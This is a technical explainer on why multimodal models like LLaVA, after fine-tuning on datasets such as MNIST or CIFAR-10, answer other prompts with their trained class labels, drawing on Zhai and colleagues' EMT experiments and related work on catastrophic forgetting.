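# Hallucinated labels from fine-tuning: why a fine-tuned multimodal model answers with classes from its training set regardless of the prompt

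## How a model that answers in free text is trained to name image classes

A multimodal model is a language model that receives an image as well as text and answers in text. Developers often fine-tune such a model, which means training it further on a smaller, narrower dataset to improve it at one job. After fine-tuning on labelled images, a model may keep naming the classes in that dataset even when given quite different images or questions.

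Zhai, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Catastrophic Forgetting in Multimodal Large Language Models*, fine-tuned LLaVA, an open-source multimodal model, on pictures of handwritten digits. They then gave it a photograph of an airplane, asked what the object was, and told it to answer with one of ten words: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship or truck. The model replied, "The airplane is 8." The reply contains the right word but classifies the airplane as a digit, although no digit was among the ten permitted answers.

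### From an image to an answer

An image passes through LLaVA's three parts in order. In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) built the first version from the vision encoder CLIP, a single matrix that serves as the projector, and the language model Vicuna.

The vision encoder turns the image into a list of feature vectors. According to *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), a textbook on multimodal models, the encoder usually cuts the image into square patches, for example 16 by 16 pixels, and converts each patch into a vector. Further layers then mix information between the patches, so that the vector for a patch of an aircraft's wing also reflects the fuselage next to it.

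The projector converts the encoder's feature vectors $Z$ into vectors that the language model can take as input. It computes $H = W \cdot Z$, where $W$ is a matrix learned in training, and each vector in $H$ has the same length as the vector for each piece of text. The language model then receives the image vectors and the question's vectors as one sequence.

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, tens of thousands of them, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. For an image $v$ and a question $q$, the probability of a whole answer with tokens $a_1$ to $a_n$ is therefore a product:

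$$p(a_1,\dots,a_n \mid v, q) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(a_i \mid v, q, a_1,\dots,a_{i-1})$$

The model wrote "The airplane is 8." piece by piece in this way. A digit must have been among the more likely continuations, given the photograph, the question and the words it had already written, "The airplane is".

Newer models still use this design. Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*, describe the same three parts in LLaVA-OneVision, LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen2.5-VL. *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* (2026) also presents LLaVA's design as typical, but with a small neural network as the projector instead of the single matrix LLaVA first used.

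### From class labels to conversations

Zhai and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA on four image datasets, each in a separate run:

- MNIST holds 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits, in ten classes from 0 to 9.
- CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, lists its ten classes, which are the ten permitted answers in the airplane question.
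- CIFAR-100 holds 60,000 images of the same size in 100 narrower classes, such as butterfly, rocket and pickup truck. Airplane is not one of them.
- miniImageNet, which *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* (2016) introduced, holds 60,000 colour images of 84 by 84 pixels in 100 classes, among them African hunting dog and aircraft carrier.

None of these datasets contains questions or sentences. One CIFAR-10 file format stores each image as 3,073 bytes. The first byte is the class, given as a number from 0 to 9, and the other 3,072 are pixel values. A separate file lists the name for each class number. A language model trains on text, so someone has to turn these numbers into words.

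Zhai and colleagues used a template to write a two-turn conversation for every image. The user supplies the image and asks, "What is the object in the image?", and the model answers, "The object is a(n) airplane." They built the records for the other datasets on the same pattern. The "a(n)" is literal because one string had to serve for every class, and the fine-tuned models reproduce it in answers such as "The object is a(n) deer." The class names that occur as answers in such data are the trained labels. For a model fine-tuned on MNIST, they are only the ten digits.

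The question in the record is an open prompt, which does not list the permitted answers, while the question about the airplane was a closed prompt, which does. Fine-tuning therefore used only the short question, and the test added an instruction and a list of answers to that kind of question.

Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, to make the answer in each record more probable. The error is measured by the cross-entropy loss, which for one token is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct token. If the correct token is "airplane" and the model gives it a probability of 0.9, the loss for that token is about 0.1. If the probability is 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. The loss for a record is the sum over the answer's tokens, which are the only ones Liu and colleagues count. The image and the question influence the prediction,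 but the model isn't trained to predict the question.

The probabilities at each position add up to one, so raising the correct token's probability lowers the combined probability of all the others. The CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 images, which make 50,000 records that begin "The object is a(n)" and continue with one of ten class names, so none of them trains the model to continue any other way.

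This method teaches the task well. In *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?* (2024), Zhang, Unell and colleagues used a similar template to fine-tune a later LLaVA model on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The model's accuracy rose from 22.8 percent, measured with an open prompt before training, to 85.7 percent. A conventional classifier on top of LLaVA's own vision encoder reached 85.2 percent. A developer who wants a model to name these classes therefore has good reason to fine-tune it this way, and the trouble appears only on other inputs.

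### Which weights the training changes

Fine-tuning can change all of a model's weights or a small part of them. The smallest option for LLaVA is to train only the projector, which leaves the language model unchanged but alters the vectors it receives for a given image. Liu and colleagues built LLaVA by first training the projector alone on 595,000 captioned images, then training the projector and the language model together on 158,000 examples of instructions and answers.

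Full fine-tuning of the language model updates every one of its weights, which for a model with billions of them takes a great deal of memory. LoRA is a cheaper substitute. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, leave each original weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and add to it the product of two small matrices, so that for an input $x$ the layer computes

$$h = W_0 x + BAx$$

Training changes only $A$ and $B$. The matrix $B$ starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly like the original. If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With $B$ eight columns wide and $A$ eight rows high, they contain 65,536 numbers together, or 0.4 percent as many. Hu and colleagues note that subtracting $BA$ recovers $W_0$, so one can switch between tasks by swapping the small matrices.

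Zhai and colleagues compared training the projector alone with training it and applying LoRA to the language model. They did not have the computing resources for full fine-tuning. The model that called the airplane an 8 was fine-tuned with LoRA. The vision encoder stayed frozen in both versions, so it produced the same feature vectors for the airplane after fine-tuning as before, and the fault must lie after the encoder.

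### Why the restriction to trained labels needs explaining

A conventional image classifier also has a vision network, but its last layer has one output for each class. A classifier for MNIST produces ten scores, one per digit, and the highest score is its answer. Given a photograph of an airplane, it will return a digit because its last layer has no other outputs.

A multimodal model has no such layer. Zhai and colleagues note that one can also regard each step of text generation as classification over the entire vocabulary. Fine-tuning on MNIST does not remove any tokens from that vocabulary. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so the model can still give other answers, and the digit-trained model's reply does contain the word "airplane". Fine-tuning changes which answers are probable, and the open question is why training on pictures of digits should do this for a photograph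 of an airplane.

This behaviour is stranger still because it is hard to confine a multimodal model to a list of classes by asking. Zhang and colleagues observed that a model may generate text that matches none of the candidate classes even when the prompt lists them. They instead computed the probability of each class name and chose the most probable, which raised one LLaVA model's accuracy on ImageNet from 22.8 to 35.3 percent. Fine-tuning on MNIST restricted a model's answers without any such intervention at test time, and to a list of classes unrelated to the question.

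### Hallucinated labels and other errors

A hallucinated label is a label from the fine-tuning data that the model gives as its answer even though it is wrong for the image or does not answer the question. The term applies to inputs from outside the fine-tuning task. The "8" in the airplane reply is wrong for the image and does not answer the question.

A hallucinated label can still be true of the image. Suppose a model fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 is given a miniImageNet photograph of a French bulldog, with a prompt that lists the permitted answers, and it answers "dog". The animal is a dog, but "dog" by itself is a CIFAR-10 class and not a miniImageNet class, so the model has answered from the wrong list. Whether such a reply is scored as correct depends on the judge, the rule or model that marks the answers.

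An ordinary misclassification is a wrong choice among the classes the question is about. In an example from Zhai and colleagues, LLaVA mistook a handwritten 0 for an 8 before they fine-tuned it. The airplane reply was also "8", but here a digit was the right kind of answer. If a model trained on CIFAR-10 calls a CIFAR-10 cat a dog, that is also a misclassification, even though "dog" is a trained label, because the model is doing the task it was trained for, but badly.

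Most research on hallucination in multimodal models concerns a different fault. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) studied object hallucination, in which a model's description mentions objects that are inconsistent with the image, such as a fork beside a plate when there is no fork. Researchers usually measure it by counting the false objects in captions or by asking the model yes-or-no questions about particular objects, according to *Evaluating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models based on Context-Aware Object Similarities* (Datta and Sundararaman, 2025). The two faults can coincide, as when a model fine-tuned on miniImageNet called the airplane an "aircraft carrier", which was both an absent object and a trained label. Training data also plays a part in both, since Li and colleagues found that models were prone to hallucinate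 objects that appear often in their instruction data. But object hallucination can occur without narrow fine-tuning, and a model that answers "8" for an airplane isn't really describing a numeral in the photograph.

Zhai and colleagues use "hallucination" more broadly. They apply it to LENS, which answered a closed prompt by listing eight of the ten permitted classes, and to InstructBLIP, which wrote "a picture of a fish in a tank" where the label was "aquarium fish". Neither model had been fine-tuned on the datasets in question, so these replies are failures to follow the instruction, not hallucinated labels.

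### Catastrophic forgetting

The title of the 2023 paper classifies the airplane reply as catastrophic forgetting, a loss of performance on earlier tasks after training on a new one. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, trace the term to 1989 work by McCloskey and Cohen and list reports of the phenomenon in image classifiers, game-playing systems and language models. The digit-trained LLaVA fits the definition, since its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 57 to 7 percent.

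However, the description does not explain the reply. Accuracy would have fallen just as far if the model had produced gibberish, refused to answer, or named one of the other nine objects every time. The fall also does not show that the model no longer recognises airplanes. *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026) argues more generally that accuracy figures do not distinguish a network that has lost what it learned from one that can no longer access it.

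Experiments on text-only models show that a model can fail at a task while keeping most of the knowledge it needs. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), a model learned one task and then a second, and within 150 training steps on the second its accuracy on the first dropped from nearly 100 percent to around 10. The researchers then retrained the model on half of the first task's data and tested it on the other half, where accuracy should have stayed near zero if the knowledge had been lost. Accuracy returned to nearly 100 percent for models taken from those first 150 steps, and to 96 percent for the model at the end of the second task. Zhu and colleagues found a weaker version of this effect in multimodal models. Some of the performance lost after fine-tuning on one skill came back when they fine-tuned the model on a different skill, without showing it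 the earlier tasks again.

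## The 2023 experiment: LLaVA trained on one image dataset and tested on others

The airplane reply comes from an experiment in which Zhai and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA on one image dataset, tested it on that dataset and three others, and compared the scores with those from before fine-tuning. They expected some loss, because a theory of ordinary image classifiers, minority collapse, predicts that a network will confuse classes that are missing from its later training data. Zhai, Tong and colleagues (2024) published the study in January at the Conference on Parsimony and Learning, under the slightly changed title *Investigating the Catastrophic Forgetting in Multimodal Large Language Model Fine-Tuning*.

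The researchers designed a test to find out how much of the vision encoder's ability to classify images remains in a multimodal model, because other tests of these models at the time focused on reasoning or hallucination.

### The four steps of EMT

The test is called EMT, short for Evaluating MulTimodality. It treats a multimodal model as an image classifier:

1. The tester gives the model an image from a classification dataset.
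2. The tester asks the model to classify the image, using a closed prompt, and collects the reply.
3. Another language model, GPT-3.5, decides whether the reply names the correct class.
4. The tester computes accuracy, which is the share of replies that GPT-3.5 accepted.

The CIFAR-10 prompt begins with the question "What is the object in the image?", followed by the instruction "Please only answer a single object in" and the ten class names. The CIFAR-100 and miniImageNet prompts have the same wording but list 100 class names each. The MNIST prompt replaces "object" with "number" and lists the digits 0 to 9.

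The third step is needed because LLaVA answers in sentences. "The object in the image is a deer" is correct, but a program looking for an exact match with "deer" would reject it. GPT-3.5 instead judges each reply. It receives the correct label and LLaVA's reply, but not the image, and answers yes or no to whether the prediction matches the label. It rejected "The airplane is 8." because the sentence doesn't classify anything.

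### How untuned models compared with their own vision encoders

Before fine-tuning, Zhai and colleagues ran EMT on four existing multimodal models: LLaVA, Otter, InstructBLIP and LENS. LLaVA-7b, whose language model has about seven billion weights, classified 56.71 percent of the CIFAR-10 images correctly, while its CLIP vision encoder alone scored 95.39 percent. The difference was larger on miniImageNet, where LLaVA-7b scored 14.12 percent and its encoder 78.92. With two sizes each of LLaVA and InstructBLIP, there were 24 such comparisons. The multimodal model scored higher than its encoder in only one, when InstructBLIP-7b scored 94.95 percent on CIFAR-10 and its encoder 89.72.

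CLIP's task is easier in this comparison. It compares the image with a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a cat", and picks the closest match, so it always returns a class from the list. A multimodal model has to write an acceptable name, and a loose description is marked wrong. Some of the gap may come from CLIP's easier task rather than from the multimodal model's worse recognition.

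The gap with dedicated classifiers is smaller in newer multimodal models. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested five of these models on ImageNet after correcting the labels of 625 classes by hand. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 82.4 percent on the corrected labels, against 90.0 percent for the best dedicated classifier. On the original labels, the two were almost 14 points apart. Even when the prompt named all 1,000 classes, models still gave some answers that were not on the list. Replacing each such answer with the closest listed class raised LLaVA-OneVision's score on the original labels from 43.4 to 52.7 percent, but GPT-4o's by only one point.

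The untuned scores are the baseline for the fine-tuning experiment. LLaVA-7b scored 14.12 percent on miniImageNet before fine-tuning, which is so low that almost any change in how the model answers could raise it.

### Sixteen fine-tuned models

Zhai and colleagues used the 4 July 2023 release of LLaVA in two sizes, LLaVA-7b and LLaVA-13b. They fine-tuned each size on each of the four datasets with both methods, projector-only training and LoRA, which made sixteen models. The LoRA runs also trained the projector.

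Each run lasted three epochs, or passes through the training data. The researchers then used EMT to test every finished model on all four datasets, the one it was trained on and the three it was not. For the smaller model, they also recorded scores after each epoch to see when they dropped.

The table gives the accuracy of LLaVA-7b in percent. In cells with two numbers, the first is the accuracy after one epoch and the second is the accuracy after three.

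| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | miniImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.96 | 56.71 | 34.53 | 14.12 |
| Projector only, MNIST | 97.21 → 98.03 | 9.20 → 9.26 | 10.38 → 9.96 | 5.88 → 6.14 |
| Projector only, CIFAR-10 | 20.45 → 17.10 | 90.54 → 92.23 | 47.34 → 36.24 | 34.90 → 30.76 |
| Projector only, CIFAR-100 | 26.16 → 17.88 | 64.54 → 31.54 | 72.94 → 83.86 | 33.86 → 22.61 |
| Projector only, miniImageNet | 0.67 → 6.36 | 49.46 → 38.99 | 38.07 → 24.99 | 68.69 → 77.69 |
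| LoRA, MNIST | 98.52 → 99.71 | 11.41 → 7.03 | 0.57 → 1.55 | 0.28 → 1.04 |
| LoRA, CIFAR-10 | 0.01 → 2.80 | 89.92 → 94.59 | 0.44 → 3.06 | 15.58 → 17.90 |
| LoRA, CIFAR-100 | 0.01 → 0.26 | 3.29 → 2.47 | 84.46 → 92.15 | 13.17 → 14.14 |
| LoRA, miniImageNet | 0.01 → 0.24 | 8.04 → 4.41 | 4.78 → 5.14 | 88.77 → 95.34 |
| *Guessing from the list* | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |

### LoRA training did most of its damage in the first epoch

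All eight runs improved the model on the dataset it was trained on. For example, three epochs of LoRA training on CIFAR-10 raised accuracy on that dataset from 56.71 to 94.59 percent. But the model's accuracy fell from 34.53 to 3.06 percent on CIFAR-100 and from 56.96 to 2.80 percent on MNIST.

This was typical of the LoRA runs. Each method produced twelve scores on datasets the model had not trained on. The untuned model averaged 40.6 percent on the same twelve tests. After three epochs, the average was 21.0 percent for projector-only training and 5.0 percent for LoRA. The LoRA average was already 4.8 percent after one epoch, so two more epochs made no real difference. The researchers did not test the models during the first epoch, so the decline could have started early or late in it.

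MiniImageNet is the exception among the LoRA results. The model trained on CIFAR-10 ended at 17.90 percent there, a little above the untuned model. GPT-3.5 may well have accepted the trained label "dog" for some of the dog breeds in miniImageNet, so the score probably doesn't mean that the model kept or gained any skill at the task.

With the settings the researchers chose, LoRA training harmed accuracy on other datasets much more than projector-only training did, even when both methods had learned the training dataset about equally well. After one epoch on CIFAR-10, the LoRA model scored 89.92 percent on that dataset and the projector-only model scored 90.54. On CIFAR-100, however, they scored 0.44 and 47.34 percent, and on MNIST they scored 0.01 and 20.45 percent. The miniImageNet runs are harder to interpret because LoRA reached 95.34 percent on miniImageNet in three epochs, while projector-only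 training reached 77.69. The LoRA models could have lost more accuracy on other datasets simply because they had changed more to fit the new task.

Zhai and colleagues fine-tuned two models for one epoch on miniImageNet, one by training only the projector and the other with LoRA, and gave both CIFAR-10 images. For a cat, the projector-only model answered "The object is a(n) cat." and the LoRA model answered "The object is a(n) black-footed ferret." For a deer, the answers were "deer" and "white wolf". Both models had learned the sentence from the training template. The LoRA model also answered with miniImageNet classes, while the projector-only model could still use other labels, since cat and deer are not in miniImageNet.

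A plausible reason is that projector-only training leaves the language model unchanged, so it processes the instruction and the list of classes as it did before, while LoRA also changes how the model responds to the text of the question.

Training only the projector still greatly lowered scores on other datasets. One epoch on MNIST lowered the score on CIFAR-10 from 56.71 to 9.20 percent, and one epoch on miniImageNet lowered the score on MNIST from 56.96 to 0.67 percent. Altered image vectors can evidently make the model stop naming digits, even when the prompt asks for one and the language model is unchanged.

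### The larger model lost less, but not reliably

LLaVA-13b scored higher than the smaller model before fine-tuning and kept more of its performance afterward. Its average over the twelve tests on other datasets was 49.1 percent before fine-tuning, 33.5 percent after three epochs of projector-only training and 13.8 percent after three epochs of LoRA. Training its projector on CIFAR-10 raised its MNIST score from 53.84 to 64.98 percent, while the same training cut the smaller model's MNIST score by more than two thirds.

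In one case, LoRA did less harm than training the projector alone. After training on MNIST, the larger model scored 38.09 percent on CIFAR-10 with LoRA and 22.63 percent with the projector alone. The smaller model with LoRA had scored 7.03 percent on the same test.

In the worst case, the larger model did no better than the smaller one. Both scored 0.24 percent on MNIST after LoRA training on miniImageNet. Their scores on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 after that training were also within a point of each other. Zhai and colleagues give the larger model's EMT scores only after three epochs, so we can't compare how quickly the two models declined.

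### The benefit of brief training

Training on one dataset sometimes improved accuracy on another. One epoch of projector-only training on CIFAR-10 raised LLaVA-7b's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 34.53 to 47.34 percent, and on miniImageNet from 14.12 to 34.90 percent. Training on each of the three colour photograph datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and miniImageNet) and testing on the other two gives six scores. After one epoch, five of them were above the baseline. The sixth, accuracy on CIFAR-10 after training on miniImageNet, fell from 56.71 to 49.46 percent.

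More training reversed much of this gain, most clearly in the model whose projector the researchers trained on CIFAR-100. Over three epochs, its accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 72.94 to 76.68 to 83.86 percent, while its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 64.54 to 52.26 to 31.54 percent, far below the untuned model's 56.71 percent. After three epochs, three of the six scores were still above the untuned model's, two of them on miniImageNet.

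Zhai and colleagues attribute the rise and the fall to two different effects. The first is better alignment between image and text features. LLaVA's original training had prepared the projector only imperfectly for naming a single object, and training on CIFAR-10 adjusts it for that task. The projector applies the same matrix to every image, so an adjustment learned from small pictures of cats and trucks can also help with a photograph from miniImageNet.

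The second effect is overfitting, in which a model adapts to peculiarities of its training data that don't hold elsewhere. After training has made the generally useful adjustments to the projector, further epochs can still reduce the training loss by fitting the projector more closely to the one dataset, but this makes its vectors for other kinds of images worse. By this explanation, LoRA models overfit almost immediately because training changes the language model as well as the projector.

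In the projector-only runs, only the projector changed, so both the gains and the losses must have come from it. But Zhai and colleagues inferred better alignment from the accuracy scores and did not measure how close the image vectors were to the corresponding text. The gains might instead reflect how the replies were worded. Untuned LLaVA had described one CIFAR-10 bird as "a large black bird", while the fine-tuned models usually gave only a class name, which the GPT-3.5 judge might accept more often. When the researchers instead scored replies by their similarity to the class names, one epoch on CIFAR-10 left accuracy almost unchanged on CIFAR-100 (from 44.87 to 45.43 percent) and slightly lower on miniImageNet (from 28.35 to 27.08 percent). The benefit of brief training is therefore much less certain than the damage from LoRA.

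The benefit did not extend to handwritten digits. One epoch of fine-tuning on any of the three colour datasets reduced LLaVA-7b's accuracy on MNIST, to 26.16 percent at best, and one epoch on MNIST reduced its accuracy on all three colour datasets. Zhai and colleagues conclude that a diverse training dataset causes less forgetting. If so, the number of classes can't be the kind of diversity that matters most, because CIFAR-10 has ten classes, the same as MNIST, and training on it raised accuracy on miniImageNet more than training on any other dataset did. MNIST also differs from the other datasets in that its images are grey, they show written symbols instead of objects, and its labels are digits. Four datasets are too few to tell which of these differences was responsible.

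### What accuracy below chance means

After LoRA training on miniImageNet, LLaVA-7b scored 0.24 percent on MNIST. A model that could no longer tell one digit from another would still score about 10 percent if it followed the instruction, whether it picked digits at random or answered "3" every time. Zhai and colleagues tested on a random 20 percent of each training set, which for MNIST is 12,000 images. The model labeled about 29 of them correctly, compared with the roughly 1,200 expected from guessing.

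A score this low means that the model was hardly ever choosing among the permitted answers. Let $s$ be the share of replies that name a digit, and let $a$ be the accuracy among those replies. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = s \times a$$

If the model was only guessing whenever it named a digit, $a$ is 0.1 and $s$ is 0.0024 / 0.1, or 2.4 percent. If it still recognised some digits, $a$ was higher and $s$ even lower. Either way, at least 97 percent of the replies were something other than a permitted digit. The estimate assumes that GPT-3.5 accepted correct digits when they appeared, and that the model did not systematically pick wrong ones. The second assumption is reasonable because a model would have to distinguish the digits quite well to avoid the correct one so consistently.

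The scores after one epoch are more extreme. Models trained with LoRA on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or miniImageNet each scored 0.01 percent on MNIST, or one correct answer in 12,000. After the second epoch, the miniImageNet model got none right. These models had been trained on a question about an object, while the MNIST question is about a number, so the failure did not depend on reusing the training question.

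Zhai and colleagues also fine-tuned the CLIP encoder by itself. After 15 epochs on MNIST, CLIP scored 9.18 percent on CIFAR-10, 0.99 percent on CIFAR-100 and 1.00 percent on miniImageNet, all close to chance. Even a badly damaged CLIP does about as well as chance because it can only choose from the list of labels it receives. LLaVA can do worse because it can write anything, including answers that aren't on the list.

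The argument works best for the tests with ten classes. With 100 classes, random guessing would score 1 percent, and after three epochs of LoRA fine-tuning on MNIST the model scored 1.55 percent on CIFAR-100 and 1.04 percent on miniImageNet. Judging from these scores alone, it could have been guessing from the list. In such cases, we can only tell what the model was doing by reading its replies.

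### Limits of the experiment

The scores on the trained dataset are probably too high. The researchers tested on images drawn from the training sets, so a model fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 had already seen every CIFAR-10 image in its test, along with the correct answer. Its score of 94.59 percent therefore partly reflects memory. The scores on the other datasets, which show the failure, don't have this problem because the fine-tuning didn't include those images.

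EMT's prompts also all ask for a class and list the permitted answers, so the experiment doesn't test captioning, counting or ordinary conversation, and it doesn't show what the models would have answered without a list. The prompt for the three colour datasets opens with the training question, so a differently worded prompt might have triggered the trained answer less often.

A later test without a list also found losses in accuracy. In *Bridging Coarse and Fine Recognition*, Yi, Lin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 12,000 images of 120 dog breeds, mixed with 24,000 general questions and answers meant to preserve its other abilities. They then asked it to name the main object in an image and counted exact matches. Accuracy rose from 26.7 to 73.8 percent on dogs, but fell from 21.5 to 5.2 percent on birds, from 20.3 to 12.8 on flowers and from 18.7 to 14.1 on ImageNet. These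 accuracy figures don't show how often the model called a bird or a flower by the name of a dog breed.

The 2023 results come from a single model family, with one score for each setting and no repeated runs to show how much the scores vary by chance. Zhai and colleagues also did not vary the learning rate, which determines how far each training step moves the weights, and they don't report the rate they used for LLaVA. A smaller rate might have preserved more of the model's abilities, so the comparison between LoRA and projector-only training holds only for these runs. Zhai and colleagues did not release their code, which makes the results harder to check.

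Newer models failed more narrowly when trained gently. In *Fine-tuning MLLMs Without Forgetting Is Easier Than You Think*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a clear drop in performance only when they asked new questions about familiar kinds of images. The severe form still occurs. In *Lost in Read-out* (2026), models fully trained to rate image quality answered none of 40 factual questions and wrote about image quality instead.

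## Which wrong class the model names, and what it still sees

Accuracy scores count a fine-tuned model's wrong answers but don't distinguish one wrong answer from another. To find out which labels came out instead, Zhai and colleagues counted the replies that LLaVA gave to miniImageNet photographs after three epochs of LoRA training on CIFAR-10. They published the most common replies, at most three per class, for ten of the 100 classes, with roughly 120 test images in each. The columns give the percentage of photographs that received each label, and a blank means that they list no figure for it:

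| Photograph | dog | cat | deer | horse | bird | ship | airplane |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| African hunting dog | 62.12 | | 24.24 | | 6.06 | | |
| Arctic fox | 73.53 | 17.65 | 4.41 | | | | |
| French bulldog | 94.64 | 3.57 | 0.89 | | | | |
| Gordon setter | 94.81 | | | 1.48 | 1.48 | | |
| Ibizan hound | 88.97 | | 1.47 | 8.82 | | | |
| Newfoundland | 93.69 | | | 2.70 | | 0.90 | |
| Saluki | 85.19 | | | 11.11 | 2.78 | | |
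| Tibetan mastiff | 98.28 | | | 1.72 | | | |
| Walker hound | 96.67 | | 0.83 | 1.67 | | | |
| Aircraft carrier | | | | | | 75.21 | 24.79 |

These labels depend on the image. A model that picked at random from its ten trained labels would call about one French bulldog in ten a dog, and a model that defaulted to a single label would call the aircraft carriers dogs too. This model called most of the carriers ships and the rest airplanes. The airplane answers may also be partly right, since carriers often have aircraft on deck.

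The rarer replies also depend on the image. The model answered "horse" for 11.11 percent of salukis and 8.82 percent of Ibizan hounds, but for fewer than 3 percent of Newfoundlands, Tibetan mastiffs and Walker hounds. Salukis and Ibizan hounds are tall, thin dogs with long legs, so their shape may explain the mistake. However, each of these percentages represents only about a dozen photographs.

Zhai and colleagues conclude that the model picks the trained label that looks most like the true class, and that the visual information survives fine-tuning. They say classes outside their table follow the same pattern, but all ten classes in the table have an obvious counterpart in CIFAR-10, and seven of them are dog breeds. They give no figures for classes such as coral reef or street sign, which resemble none of the ten trained labels.

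### Broader, related and mixed answers

Individual replies from other runs show what happens with different lists of trained labels.

| Image | Fine-tuned on | Label in the reply | How it relates to the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| French bulldog | CIFAR-10 | dog | Broader but true |
| Aircraft carrier | CIFAR-10 | ship | Broader but true |
| Truck | miniImageNet | garbage truck | Narrower, possibly true |
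| Airplane | miniImageNet | aircraft carrier | Related but false |
| Cat | miniImageNet | black-footed ferret | Related but false |
| Deer | miniImageNet | white wolf | Related but false |
| Frog | miniImageNet | rhinoceros beetle | Related but false |
| Airplane | CIFAR-100 | butterfly | Related but false |
| Airplane | MNIST | 8 | Mixed: "The airplane is 8." |

Whether the answer is correct depends largely on whether the training classes are broad enough to cover the test images. CIFAR-10 has broad class names, so a model trained on it can often describe a miniImageNet photograph correctly but in less detail. The class names in miniImageNet are mostly narrow, so a model limited to them can't label an ordinary cat as a cat and instead names a more specific animal, usually the wrong one.

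The reply "butterfly" for an airplane suggests that appearance matters more than meaning. A butterfly has wings like an airplane, while CIFAR-100 also contains the class "rocket", which is closer to an airplane in kind. But this is only one reply, and other labels fit both explanations. A garbage truck, for example, resembles a truck in both looks and meaning.

The reply "The airplane is 8." fits neither explanation, because no digit resembles an airplane in looks or in meaning.

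### A common bonus for the trained labels

A simple model of fine-tuning can account for most of these answers. Suppose that training leaves the model's evidence about the image intact and adds the same bonus to the score of every trained label. The score that an answer has before softmax is called its logit. Let $p(y)$ be the probability of answer $y$ before fine-tuning, $T$ the set of trained labels and $b$ the bonus. The new probability is

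$$p'(y) = \begin{cases} p(y)\,e^{b}/Z & \text{if } y \text{ is in } T \\ p(y)/Z & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $Z$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one again.

In a hypothetical example, a model is shown a photograph of an airplane and assigns a probability of 0.60 to "airplane", 0.02 to "aircraft carrier" and 0.38 to all other answers combined. Fine-tuning on miniImageNet then adds 5 to the logit of "aircraft carrier", which multiplies the odds of that answer by $e^5$, or about 148.

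| Answer | Before | After the bonus | After renormalising |
|---|---|---|---|
| airplane | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| aircraft carrier | 0.02 | 2.97 | 0.75 |
| all other answers | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.10 |

"Aircraft carrier" now wins easily, although the model's evidence for an airplane is the same as before.

The other trained labels receive the bonus too, but this hardly changes the result. If "garbage truck" held 0.0002 of the 0.38, the same bonus would still leave it below 0.01, because multiplying two probabilities by the same number doesn't change their ratio. "Aircraft carrier" was a hundred times as likely as "garbage truck" before fine-tuning and remains so afterward. The bonus makes a trained label the most likely answer, and the image determines which one.

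The bonus must also be large enough. "Aircraft carrier" overtakes "airplane" only when $b$ exceeds $\ln(0.60/0.02)$, or about 3.4. A label that fits the image less well needs a larger bonus. If the untuned model gave "8" a probability of one in a million for this photograph, the bonus would have to exceed about 13.

The bonus would explain the airplane reply only if it also depended on the position in the sentence. The model wrote "airplane" first and a digit only after "is". The class name comes at the end of the sentence in the fine-tuning records, so a preference for digits that is strong there and weak earlier would produce such a reply.

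Zhai and colleagues did not measure logits, and a less favourable explanation fits the dog replies equally well. Training on CIFAR-10 might have replaced the model's detailed knowledge with a crude rule that sorts every image into ten groups. Such a model would also call a French bulldog a dog but could no longer tell it from a saluki. Replies that contain only trained labels can't show which explanation is right.

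### Object names in the replies of digit-trained models

The models trained on MNIST provide a better test because their replies can include the name of an object as well as a digit. Zhai and colleagues rescored these replies using CLIP's text encoder instead of GPT-3.5. They turned each reply and each class name into a vector, and took the class whose vector was nearest to the reply's as the model's answer. By this method, "The airplane is 8." counts as "airplane".

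The text encoder receives the reply but not the image. It can therefore match replies to the right classes more often than chance only if the replies contain information about the image. These are the scores for LLaVA-7b, in percent, before and after three epochs of training on MNIST:

| Test images | Untuned | Projector only | LoRA | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 68.10 | 80.87 | 61.95 | 10 |
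| CIFAR-100 | 44.87 | 59.04 | 42.42 | 1 |
| miniImageNet | 28.35 | 49.29 | 29.03 | 1 |

GPT-3.5 accepted only 7.03 percent of the LoRA model's CIFAR-10 replies as correct, but 61.95 percent of all its replies were closest in meaning to the correct class. By the second measure, the LoRA model scored within about six percentage points of the untuned model on all three datasets. The projector-only model scored higher than the untuned model, perhaps only because its replies were easier to match to a class.

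The LoRA model's score on CIFAR-10 also rose during training, from 39.84 percent after one epoch to 55.79 after two and 61.95 after three. The second and third epochs used only handwritten digits, which can't have taught the model anything about airplanes or frogs, so it must still have had this knowledge after the first epoch, when fewer of its replies showed it.

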